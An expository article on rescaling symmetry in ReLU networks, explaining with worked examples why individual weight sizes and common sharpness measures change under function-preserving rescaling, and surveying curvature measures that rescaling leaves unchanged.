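# Rescaling symmetry in ReLU networks and the weight quantities an explanation can cite

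## How ReLU weights can be rescaled without changing the output

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights and biases. It takes in values, such as the brightness of pixels, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons to produce output values. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, and each neuron has a bias. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Hidden neurons are those between the input and the output. Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually by gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on examples.

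ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio made an early case for using it in networks with many layers. They noted that with freshly initialized weights, about half of the hidden neurons' outputs are exactly zero. A neuron is on for a given input if its sum is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the record of which hidden neurons are on for that input. Once the pattern is fixed, the rest of the computation is only multiplying and adding.

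If you multiply the incoming weights and bias of any hidden neuron in a ReLU network by a positive number, and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network's output stays the same for every input. Glorot and colleagues listed a layer-by-layer version of this among the potential problems with ReLU, as a kind of ill-conditioning. It also makes the weights harder to interpret, because their size is partly arbitrary.

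### Rescaling one neuron

The redundancy comes from one property of ReLU. For any λ > 0,

ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z).

For any λ > 0, ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z). If z is positive, so is λz, and both sides equal λz. If z is zero or negative, so is λz, and both sides equal zero. Mathematicians call this property positive homogeneity. It does not extend to negative λ. For example, with λ = −1 and z = 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is −1.

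Now take a hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v. Its contribution to the next sum is v·ReLU(w·x + b), where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. After rescaling by λ the contribution is

(v/λ)·ReLU(λw·x + λb) = (v/λ)·λ·ReLU(w·x + b) = v·ReLU(w·x + b),

which is what it was before. If the neuron feeds several others, every outgoing weight needs the same division. The bias has to go along with the incoming weights; otherwise the neuron would switch on and off at different inputs.

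A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 6·ReLU(x₂).

Call the neurons A and B. A has incoming weights 3 and 4, whose Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is 5, and outgoing weight 2. B has incoming norm 1 and outgoing weight 6. Ranked by incoming norm, A is the bigger neuron, five times bigger. Rescaling A by λ = 1/10 turns the network into

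f(x) = 20·ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂) + 6·ReLU(x₂).

| | A before | A after | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming norm | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| Incoming norm × outgoing weight | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Output of the neuron at x = (1, 1) | 7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Contribution to f at x = (1, 1) | 14 | 14 | 6 |

B now has the larger incoming norm and A the larger outgoing weight, which reverses both rankings, but f is the same function. At x = (1, 1), for example, both versions return 20. The largest single weight in the network was B's 6 and is now A's 20. The sum of all squared weights, a common measure of a network's size, has risen from 66 to 437.25.

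The rescaling leaves the activation pattern unchanged for every input, because neuron A still switches on and off along the same line, whether it is written as 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0 or 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ = 0. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) set out to recover an unknown network's weights by feeding it inputs and observing its outputs. For the same reason, the switching boundary of a first-layer neuron gave them its incoming weights and bias only up to a constant factor.

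### One free number per hidden neuron

In a deep network, the same weight can be outgoing for one hidden neuron and incoming for the next. The rescaling in *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives each hidden neuron v its own positive number λᵥ, and gives the inputs and outputs the number 1. A weight w from neuron u to neuron v becomes (λᵥ/λᵤ)·w, and the bias b of neuron v becomes λᵥ·b.

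After rescaling, every neuron u in the first hidden layer outputs λᵤ times its old value. The weight from u to a neuron v in the next layer has been multiplied by λᵥ/λᵤ, so λᵤ cancels and v receives its old sum multiplied by λᵥ. Because the ReLU is positively homogeneous, v then outputs λᵥ times its old value, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The output neurons have λ = 1, so the network's output is unchanged.

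Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, add that the order of the rescalings does not matter and that every rescaling has an inverse. Any sequence of rescalings amounts to exactly one positive factor per hidden neuron. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) trained a network with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each on images of handwritten digits, so 8,000 factors can be chosen freely. The layer-by-layer version from 2011 would allow only two. The network has far more weights than factors, roughly 19 million, but each weight connects to at least one hidden neuron, so a suitable choice of factors can give any single non-zero weight any size. Its sign does not change, because the factors are positive, and a zero weight stays zero.

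The equality is exact for real numbers, but computers round, so rescaling can change the computed output slightly. In *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, Carmo Terin (2026) fitted a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons to a noisy one-dimensional curve, rescaled the trained network at random 200 times, and compared the outputs on test inputs. The average change in output was at most 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁷, with a median of 6.68 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is rounding error, since the calculations used double precision, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The proof does not depend on this small test, but the test shows that rounding leaves the symmetry intact in a network of this size.

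### Rescaling classes and invariants

A weight setting's rescaling class is the set of all weight settings that can be reached from it by rescaling hidden neurons. Pal and Rai (2026) use the common name "orbit" for this class in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*. Every member of a class computes the same function. The two versions of f above belong to the same class, as does every other version produced by choosing a positive number for each of A and B.

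An invariant is a quantity with the same value for every member of a rescaling class. The output f(x) and the activation pattern at any x are invariants, but the incoming norm of A and the sum of squared weights are not. The third row of the table gives another invariant. As Carmo Terin points out, in a network with one hidden layer, the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing norms stays fixed, while their ratio can take any positive value. In deeper networks, getting an invariant product requires multiplying weights along a whole path from input to output.

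According to Pal and Rai, if a quantity changes when the function does not, it describes the particular weights and not the learned function. They show that such a quantity can affect results that people use, in this case the error bars that a standard method attaches to a trained network's predictions. Their smallest example is c·ReLU(ax), with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight c. One of the method's internal settings depends on a² + c², which rescaling changes, so two networks that differ only by rescaling get different error bars for identical predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which proposes a measure of a model's complexity, calls the freedom to rescale "superfluous" and says that tools for analysing networks should ideally ignore it.

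ReLU networks also have a second exact symmetry. Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer, each with its weights and bias, changes only their labels and leaves the output the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces this symmetry through many kinds of network. Some networks can compute the same function with different weights in other ways too, but rescaling and reordering are always available.

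### What "this weight is large" explains

People who study trained networks often want to say which connections matter, and the size of a weight is the easiest thing to look at. When someone says that a connection in a ReLU network matters because its weight is large, the meaning of that claim depends on what they are explaining. They could be explaining at least three things: what the network computes, how it computes it, or how training produced it.

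The sentence fails as a claim about what the network computes, because A's outgoing weight is 2 in one version of f and 20 in another, and both versions give the same output. A weight can still be large relative to something, such as the other weights on its route or an agreed scale for every neuron, but the claim then depends on that comparison, so the explanation has to state it.

The scale of the weights does matter to how training produced the network, because it affects gradient descent. Suppose the loss rises by one unit per unit of output at x = (1, 1), and training takes one step of size 0.01. In the original version, A's incoming weights go from (3, 4) to (2.98, 3.98), its outgoing weight from 2 to 1.93, and its contribution at that input from 14 to about 13.4. In the rescaled version, the incoming weights go from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.2), the outgoing weight hardly changes, and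 the contribution drops to about 6.0. The rescaled A also now switches on along a different line. After this one step, the two versions no longer compute the same function.

Neyshabur and colleagues found the same effect in full-size networks. They trained from ordinary random weights, and then again from the same weights after rescaling randomly chosen hidden neurons, typically by a factor of about ten. The network computed the same function at both starts, but gradient descent did far worse from the rescaled one, in many cases so badly that the error curves went off the plot. So the scale of the weights can affect how a network trains, even though rescaling them this way doesn't change the function the network computes at that moment.

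*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) describes a network whose eight hidden neurons start as copies of one another, each contributing an eighth of the output. The network is trained to match a single target neuron. If all eight neurons have the same split between incoming and outgoing scale, they all turn towards the target and contribute equally to the trained network's output. If instead one neuron has a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and the other seven have the reverse, the starting function is the same but training goes differently. The first neuron turns quickly and fits the target, which removes the error that would have driven the others, and their contributions shrink to zero. Both trained networks compute the same function, but one uses all eight neurons and the other uses only one.

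The setting is artificial. The inputs are Gaussian noise, the proof needs a large imbalance, and in the run that Wang plots, the favoured neuron starts with an outgoing weight about 256 times its incoming norm. Still, the result shows that rescaling the initial weights, which leaves the starting function unchanged, can change how the trained network computes its output. The two trained networks compute the same function in different ways, and no rescaling turns one into the other.

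Most of the disagreement is about the hard case, how a network computes its function. In the earlier example with x = (1, 1), A outputs 7 in one version and 0.7 in the other. If the values passed along inside the network count as part of how it works, the two versions work differently, but if only what each neuron adds to the output counts, they work the same way, because A adds 14 in both. The four main ways researchers deal with this are to measure the curvature of the loss relative to the size of the weights, multiply weights along whole paths, put every neuron on a standard scale before reading off any values, or trust the scale that training produces.

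## The argument that sharpness can be changed at will

Researchers have used the curvature of the loss to explain why some trained networks do better than others on new examples. Rescaling casts doubt on that explanation because it changes the curvature without changing the network's predictions.

Training moves the weights towards a minimum, a setting where no small change lowers the loss. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the weights move away from it, and flat if the loss rises slowly. A network generalizes well if it also does well on examples outside its training set.

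### The claim that flat minima generalize better

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, argued that a network at a flat minimum should generalize better because its weights take fewer bits to describe. At a sharp minimum a small rounding error raises the loss, so you have to write the weights with many digits, while a few are enough at a flat one. A network with a shorter description is simpler and should pick up fewer accidental patterns in its training examples. In three tests on the German stock index, their training method, which searches for flat minima, had the best average score, though in one test it beat the runner-up by only 43.62 to 43.49.

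Nearly twenty years later, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to modern networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. Gradient descent usually estimates each step from a batch of training examples rather than the whole training set. Keskar and colleagues trained six image and speech networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing a tenth of the training data. Test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points higher with small batches on all six, and the large-batch minima were far sharper. For one image network, small-batch training gave a sharpness score of about 29 and a test accuracy of 80.0%, while large-batch training gave 707 and 77.3%. Keskar and colleagues concluded that networks trained with large batches generalize worse because large batches lead to sharp minima.

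Some of their own results fit this less well. When they added altered copies of the training images, two of the large-batch networks still had sharpness scores of 469 and 271 but did slightly better on average than their small-batch counterparts. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey of training methods, describes later experiments that traced the accuracy gap to too few weight updates and closed it by adjusting the number.

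Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Two networks that compute the same function generalize equally well, so if rescaling can make one much sharper than the other, sharpness alone cannot explain how well they generalize. They made this argument for three measures of sharpness, and a network with a single hidden neuron is enough to follow most of it.

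### A curve of equivalent minima

Take f(x) = c·ReLU(ax), with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight c. There is one training example, x = 1, with target y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive a, that is

L(a, c) = ½(ac − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever ac = 1, so the minima form a curve through points such as (0.1, 10), (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The points on this curve are rescalings of one another, and they all compute the same function, ReLU(x).

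### Volume flatness

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a wide, connected region of weight settings over which the loss hardly changes. Dinh and colleagues turned this into a measure called volume ε-flatness. For a tolerance ε > 0, it is the volume of the largest connected region that contains the minimum and in which the loss stays less than ε above its value at the minimum.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. In the example, a tolerance of 0.005 lets ac range from 0.9 to 1.1, so the region is the strip between the curves c = 0.9/a and c = 1.1/a. The strip gets thinner as a grows, but not fast enough to keep its area finite. Its area between a = 1 and a = 10 is 0.2·ln 10, or about 0.46, and every further factor of ten in a adds the same amount.

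The general proof starts with a small box around the minimum, inside which the loss stays within the tolerance. Rescaling every hidden neuron by the same λ turns this box into another box with the same losses. If the layer has n₁ incoming and n₂ outgoing weights, the rescaling multiplies the volume by λ^(n₁ − n₂). When n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable λ makes the box as large as you like. When they are equal, the volume stays the same, but repeating the rescaling with a large enough λ produces infinitely many boxes that do not overlap. All the boxes lie in the same connected region, so that region has infinite volume.

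Volume flatness therefore gives every such minimum the same score and cannot rank them. This objection applies more strongly to the definition than to the 1997 method. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm measured boxes around a minimum rather than the largest connected region. Their experiments mostly used sigmoid units, whose S-shaped activation function lacks the ReLU's rescaling property, and kept the weights between −30 and 30, which rules out an infinite volume. Box volume would still be an unreliable measure in a ReLU network, because rescaling changes it whenever n₁ and n₂ differ.

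### The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and at a minimum none of them is negative. Dinh and colleagues considered two common ways to reduce them to a single number. The first is the spectral norm, which at a minimum is the largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the sharpest direction. The second is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of all the eigenvalues.

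In the example, the second derivative is c² for a and a² for c. The mixed derivative is 2ac − 1, which equals 1 at a minimum. The Hessian there is

H = [ c²  1 ; 1  a² ].

Its determinant is a²c² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero, corresponding to the direction along the curve of minima, where the loss does not change. The other eigenvalue therefore equals the trace, a² + c², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

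A small change to one weight shows what these numbers mean. At (1, 1), raising c by 0.01 takes the output to 1.01 and the loss to 0.00005. At (10, 0.1), the same change takes the output to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005, a hundred times higher. Changing a by 0.01 instead raises the loss a hundredth as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

This also undermines a natural argument that a weight matters because the loss is sensitive to it. The network computes the same function at (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), but the sensitivities differ. At (1, 1) the loss is equally sensitive to both weights. At (10, 0.1) the second derivative for c is 10,000 times the one for a, and at (0.1, 10) the ratio is reversed.

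For a whole hidden layer, rescaling by λ divides the second derivatives between incoming weights by λ², multiplies those between outgoing weights by λ², and leaves the mixed ones unchanged. Dinh and colleagues used this rule to prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose Hessian has a spectral norm above any chosen bound. A non-zero Hessian at a minimum has at least one positive diagonal entry. That entry grows without limit as λ shrinks if it belongs to an incoming weight, or as λ increases if it belongs to an outgoing weight. The largest eigenvalue is at least as big as any diagonal entry, and the trace is at least as big as the largest eigenvalue, so both grow too. If one minimum generalizes better than another, rescaling can therefore always make it the sharper of the two.

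However, rescaling cannot make every minimum arbitrarily flat. In the one-neuron example, a² + c² is at least 2 when ac = 1. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) claims that function-preserving changes can make the trace arbitrarily large or small, but Dinh and colleagues' theorem states only that rescaling can raise the spectral norm and the trace.

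### Raising many eigenvalues at once

Keskar and colleagues found that even around their sharp minima, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. A defender of flatness could therefore accept a few steep directions, so Dinh and colleagues asked how many eigenvalues rescaling can raise at once in a deep network.

Multiplying each layer's weights by its own positive factor leaves the network's function unchanged if the factors multiply to 1. One can therefore shrink every layer except the one with the fewest weights and enlarge that one to compensate. This raises the curvature throughout the shrunken layers. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, the rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen bound.

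The strength of this result depends on r, the number of non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. In the digit network from *Path-SGD*, the smallest layer connects the last 4,000 hidden neurons to the ten possible digits, so m is 40,000 weights. If the network's Hessian had 100,000 non-zero eigenvalues at some minimum, rescaling could make at least 60,000 of them arbitrarily large. If it had only 30,000, the theorem would guarantee nothing. It also guarantees nothing in the one-neuron example, where r and m are both 1. Dinh and colleagues conjectured that r − m is large for thin, deep networks, but they did not measure it. They also noted that biases can reduce how many eigenvalues rescaling can control.

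### ε-sharpness

The third measure is a simplified version of the one that Keskar and colleagues used. It looks at every weight setting θ′ within a distance ε of the minimum θ and finds the highest loss:

ε-sharpness = (max L(θ′) − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ)).

For small ε, this measure is roughly the Hessian's spectral norm times ε²/2, divided by 1 + L(θ). But it uses the actual loss at a distance from the minimum, so Dinh and colleagues gave a separate proof for it.

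Rescaling the hidden layer until the norm of its incoming weights is exactly ε puts the setting where those weights are all zero within distance ε. At that setting the network returns the same output for every input, so the highest loss within distance ε is at least the loss of that constant output. In the example with ε = 0.1, the rescaled minimum is (0.1, 10), and moving a to 0 gives an output of 0 and a loss of ½. From (1, 1), a move of the same length can raise the loss to only about 0.011.

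| | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x) |
| Volume ε-flatness | infinite | infinite |
| Second derivative for a | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second derivative for c | 1 | 100 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| ε-sharpness for ε = 0.1 | about 0.011 | about 0.50 |

The proof shows that an equivalent minimum with high ε-sharpness exists, but not that ε-sharpness can grow without limit. In this example, it can grow without limit. At (100, 0.01), for instance, raising c by 0.1 increases the output to 11 and the loss to 50.

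Keskar and colleagues' original measure used a box instead of a ball and let each weight w move by up to ε(|w| + 1). This limit is always at least ε, so the box contains the whole ball and the result also holds for this measure.

They also used a second version of the measure, which allowed movement only within a random 100-dimensional subspace of weight space. The large-batch minima were sharper by this version too, for all six networks. Dinh and colleagues said they had not been able to show a similar problem with it in ReLU networks. Their proof depends on reaching the point where all the incoming weights are zero, which a random subspace will almost never contain.

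Rescaling can still change the random-subspace version. In the one-neuron example, the curvature along a direction (p, q) of length 1 is (pc + qa)². Along the diagonal, where p = q, it is 2 at (1, 1) and about 51 at (10, 0.1), and it keeps growing with further rescaling. The same happens along almost every other fixed direction, so choosing the direction at random does not prevent this growth in this small network.

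### Changing the coordinates or the input units

Dinh and colleagues also made a wider argument that does not depend on ReLU. Rescaling moves the network to a different point in the same weight space, but you can also change the shape of the loss around a network by describing that same network with different parameters.

Suppose a model has one weight w and loss ½(w − 1)², so the curvature at the minimum is 1. If we write w = 10u and treat u as the parameter, the loss becomes ½(10u − 1)² and its curvature at the minimum is 100. A nonuniform change of parameters can stretch the axis around one minimum without changing it around the others. Dinh and colleagues plotted a one-dimensional loss whose minima all have roughly the same curvature, and showed that such a change can make any chosen minimum much flatter or sharper than the rest.

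Some common training methods reparametrize the weights in this way. Weight normalization writes a neuron's incoming weights as a length s times the direction of another vector v. The length of v then has no effect on the output, but multiplying v by 10 divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Rescaling v can therefore make a minimum as flat or as sharp as you like in these coordinates without changing the function.

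Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) answered the argument about coordinates in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*. Curvature depends on how you measure the length of a step, so when the parameters change, the measure of length should change too. A step of 1 in w is a step of 0.1 in u. If you keep measuring steps by their length in w, the curvature is 1 in both descriptions. In general, Kristiadi and colleagues multiply the Hessian by the inverse of the metric, the matrix that defines lengths, and show that the eigenvalues of the product do not depend on the coordinates. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) similarly objects that each flatness measure belongs to its own parameter space and that Dinh and colleagues compared them in a shared one.

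Neither reply addresses rescaling. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same space and are measured with the same metric, yet the curvature is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguished this case from the one they studied and left symmetries such as rescaling to future work.

The choice of how to measure sharpness also needs a reason. *Flatness After All?* (2025) points out that the right choice depends on the task, and that a sharp minimum is better for some tasks. For example, a sharp minimum can allow more precise estimates of the true values of a model's parameters, when that is the aim.

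An explanation can avoid weights altogether by citing how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. Rescaling does not affect this response, but Dinh and colleagues noted that it depends on the input's units. In the earlier example, neuron A has the sum 3x₁ + 4x₂. Suppose x₁ is a length in metres. Switching to centimetres changes the weight on x₁ from 3 to 0.03 and cuts the output's response to one unit of x₁ by the same factor of 100, while the weight on x₂ stays at 4. No rescaling of A can undo this, because rescaling multiplies both incoming weights by the same factor. An explanation that compares the weights on two inputs therefore has to state the units, even if it uses only quantities that rescaling leaves unchanged.

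### Existence proofs and trained networks

The theorems prove that badly scaled minima exist, but they don't show that training reaches them. Dinh and colleagues acknowledged that among the minima training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples "pathological" for this reason. If training usually leaves the weights on a similar scale, low sharpness could still be a useful sign of good generalization without explaining it.

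The ReLU theorems also do not closely match the networks in Keskar and colleagues' experiments, which used batch normalization. Batch normalization shifts and scales each neuron's sum to a standard average and spread before the ReLU, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number has essentially no effect on the output, even if the outgoing weights stay the same. The argument about weight normalization fits this case better, and Dinh and colleagues expected it to work in much the same way for batch normalization.

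*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes gradients as freely as curvature, and argues that the objection would therefore count equally against gradient descent. But gradient descent can work well even if it behaves differently on equivalent weights. Sharpness is meant to explain how well a network predicts, and it cannot do that alone if it differs between two networks that make identical predictions.

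The rescaling argument also leaves open whether flat minima generalize well. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalization in some settings, and found that in others some of the flattest models do not generalize. Rescaling cannot account for those failures, because it cannot make a model flatter than the flattest ones.

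The rescaling objection would not apply to a measure that gave (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) the same score. In this example, multiplying the second derivative with respect to a by a² gives such a measure, because the product, a²c², equals 1 at both points. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this product to whole layers.

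## Curvature measures that rescaling cannot change

Adding 0.1 to a weight of 0.1 doubles it, but adding 0.1 to a weight of 10 changes it by only 1%. Under ordinary sharpness, the two changes are equally large, so sharpness differs between the equivalent weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The natural fix is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. Minima that differ only by rescaling then get the same score, in networks of any size.

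### How rescaling changes the Hessian

Put all the weights and biases in one list θ. Rescaling multiplies each entry θᵢ by a positive number dᵢ, which for the weight from neuron u to neuron v is λᵥ/λᵤ. In matrix form θ becomes Dθ, where D has the numbers dᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss stays the same, so L(Dθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides with respect to θᵢ shows that the slope at the new point is the old slope divided by dᵢ. Differentiating again with respect to θⱼ gives

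Hᵢⱼ(Dθ) = Hᵢⱼ(θ)/(dᵢdⱼ), or in matrix form H(Dθ) = D⁻¹H(θ)D⁻¹.

Rescaling also multiplies θᵢθⱼ by dᵢdⱼ, so the product θᵢθⱼHᵢⱼ does not change. This holds wherever the second derivatives exist, not only at minima.

These products form a matrix called the relative Hessian. In the one-neuron example, every entry of this matrix equals 1 at every minimum. Its trace, a²H_aa + c²H_cc, is therefore always 2, while the trace of the ordinary Hessian varies from one minimum to another.

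At a minimum of the loss, the relative Hessian describes how the loss responds to percentage changes in the weights. Increasing c by 1% raises the output to 1.01 and the loss to 0.00005, whichever minimum you start from. The neuron's two weights affect the output only through their product, so increasing a by 1% has the same effect and the relative Hessian cannot rank the two weights.

The relative Hessian can still differ between networks that compute the same function in different ways. Suppose n hidden neurons each contribute 1/n of the output ReLU(x). The relative Hessian then has 2n diagonal entries of 1/n² each, so its trace is 2/n, which is 2 for one neuron and 0.25 for eight. Rescaling changes neither number. This is probably the best argument for keeping curvature, because it shows that an invariant measure can still carry information about how the network computes its function.

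### Measures built on relative changes

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, used this idea in a training method that searches for flat minima. Their adaptive sharpness is

max L(w + e) − L(w), over all moves e with ‖T⁻¹e‖ ≤ ρ.

In the simplest version, T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute weights |wᵢ|, so ρ limits the relative changes eᵢ/wᵢ. In the one-neuron example with ρ = 0.1 and the Euclidean norm, adaptive sharpness is about 0.011 at every minimum. Ordinary ε-sharpness is about the same at (1, 1) but far higher at (10, 0.1). For small ρ, adaptive sharpness at a minimum is roughly ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the relative Hessian.

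Kwon and colleagues proved that other choices of T work too, as long as rescaling changes each weight and its limit by the same factor. A limit based on the norm of a whole layer fails this condition, because rescaling one neuron changes the layer's norm, which changes the limits for the other neurons' weights.

Their second choice of T may have a similar problem. Image networks often use convolution filters, small blocks of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Kwon and colleagues give all the weights in a filter the same limit, proportional to the filter's norm, and list this among the choices that cancel rescaling. It does cancel rescaling if each filter takes input from only one channel (the counterpart of a neuron in these networks). But suppose a filter takes input from two channels, with weights 3 and 4, so its norm is 5. Rescaling the first channel can change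 the 3 to 30, which raises the norm to about 30.3. The limit for the 4 is then about six times as large, although that weight has not changed.

Zero weights are also a problem, because a percentage change can't move them. For numerical stability, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant η to every entry of T, which makes the invariance approximate. They describe the box measure of Keskar and colleagues as a special case of adaptive sharpness. That measure lets each weight change by up to ε(|w| + 1), so η is 1, which is too large to ignore. For ε = 0.1, the highest loss in the box is about 0.097 at (1, 1), 0.89 at (10, 0.1) and 63 at (100, 0.01). Without the added 1, it would be 0.022 at all three points.

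Kwon and colleagues point out that sharpness can also depend on shifts of the biases, and that removing this dependence requires the entries of T for the biases to be constant. But rescaling multiplies a neuron's bias along with its incoming weights, so constant entries make the measure depend on rescaling again.

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* combines weights and curvature differently, with one version for layers and one for neurons. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues took up the approach in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021). The layer version multiplies the squared norm of a layer's weights by the layer's curvature. This product stays the same if every neuron in the layer has the same rescaling factor, but generally changes if the factors differ. The neuron version is wᵀHw, where w holds one neuron's incoming weights and H is the part of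 the Hessian for those weights. It is a sum of entries of the relative Hessian, so no rescaling changes it.

A network with two hidden neurons shows the difference. Let f(x) = c₁ReLU(a₁x) + c₂ReLU(a₂x), with all four weights equal to 1. The only training example is x = 1 with target 2, and the loss is again half the squared error.

| | All weights 1 | Both neurons rescaled by 10 | Only the first rescaled by 10 |
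|---|---|---|---|
| Layer version (squared norm × Hessian trace, incoming weights) | 4 | 4 | 102.01 |
| Neuron version (sum of wᵀHw) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Fisher–Rao norm, squared | 16 | 16 | 16 |

*Normalized Flat Minima* (2020), by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, normalizes per neuron instead of per weight. Kwon and colleagues accept that this also cancels neuron-by-neuron rescaling, but note that the method requires a point where the gradient is zero. Training usually stops only near such a point.

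The Fisher–Rao norm in the last row comes from Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019). It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix F, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. The squared norm is the sum of all the products θᵢθⱼFᵢⱼ. F changes under rescaling by the same rule as the Hessian, so rescaling does not change the norm.

In a network without biases, however, multiplying every weight by 1 + t multiplies the output by (1 + t)ᴷ, where K is the number of layers of weights. For squared error with unit noise, the squared Fisher–Rao norm is therefore K² times the average squared output. Any two such networks with the same depth and the same function have the same norm, including the one-neuron and eight-neuron versions of ReLU(x). Because the norm measures only the size of the function, an explanation of how the network computes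 that function must cite another quantity.

### Who chooses the metric?

Kristiadi and colleagues replied to Dinh and colleagues by converting the metric along with the parameters. They trace the problem to people not stating the metric. Standard software converts the Hessian but not the metric.

Kristiadi and colleagues showed the effect on a trained network with a score that statisticians use to compare models. Switching to weight normalization changed the score from −212.7 to −227.1, although the part that came from the loss stayed at −143.4. They attributed the difference to the extra parameters that weight normalization adds and to the unconverted Hessian.

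For changes of parameters, converting works with any metric, but rescaling limits the choice. If G(θ) is the metric at θ, the measure stays the same under rescaling when

G(Dθ) = D⁻¹G(θ)D⁻¹.

The ordinary Euclidean metric is the identity matrix everywhere, so it does not adjust when the weights are rescaled, and curvature measured with it can change. A diagonal metric with entries 1/θᵢ² does adjust, provided the weights are non-zero. Multiplying the Hessian by the inverse of this metric gives a matrix with the same trace as the relative Hessian, so measuring curvature relative to the weights amounts to choosing this metric.

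Rescaling also leaves many other metrics unchanged. In the one-neuron example, if a 1% change in c counts as twice as long as a 1% change in a, the trace is 1.25 at every minimum instead of 2. In larger networks, the choice of metric can reverse which of two networks counts as flatter. The symmetry rules out some metrics but leaves more than one, so whoever reports the measure has to choose a metric and give a reason.

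One possible reason is the training method. Kristiadi and colleagues note that gradient descent implies the Euclidean metric, while Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, implies a metric based on past gradients. Using these metrics, they found that Adam reaches much sharper minima than gradient descent. But the metric differs between the methods, so the result partly reflects that choice. Neither metric meets the condition above. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient. If rescaling multiplies a weight by d, its gradient is divided by d, but the condition requires division by d².

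The Fisher matrix has a better justification, because it measures a step by how much the step changes the network's predictions. But Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it has no inverse in networks with more weights than they need, so it is not a valid metric there. The one-neuron example already has this problem, because moving along the curve of minima changes no prediction. Damping, the usual fix, adds a constant to the diagonal, which breaks the invariance in the same way as Kwon and colleagues' η. In any case, Kristiadi and colleagues do not regard invariance as a reason to prefer the Fisher matrix, and want people to choose a metric for its other merits.

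### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient needs no metric and depends on how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss falls. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) proposed it as a measure of complexity, and a later version appeared as *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings in a small ball around a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to εᵏ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent k is called the local learning coefficient. When k is small, the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so many settings near the minimum do almost as well, and the network counts as simpler.

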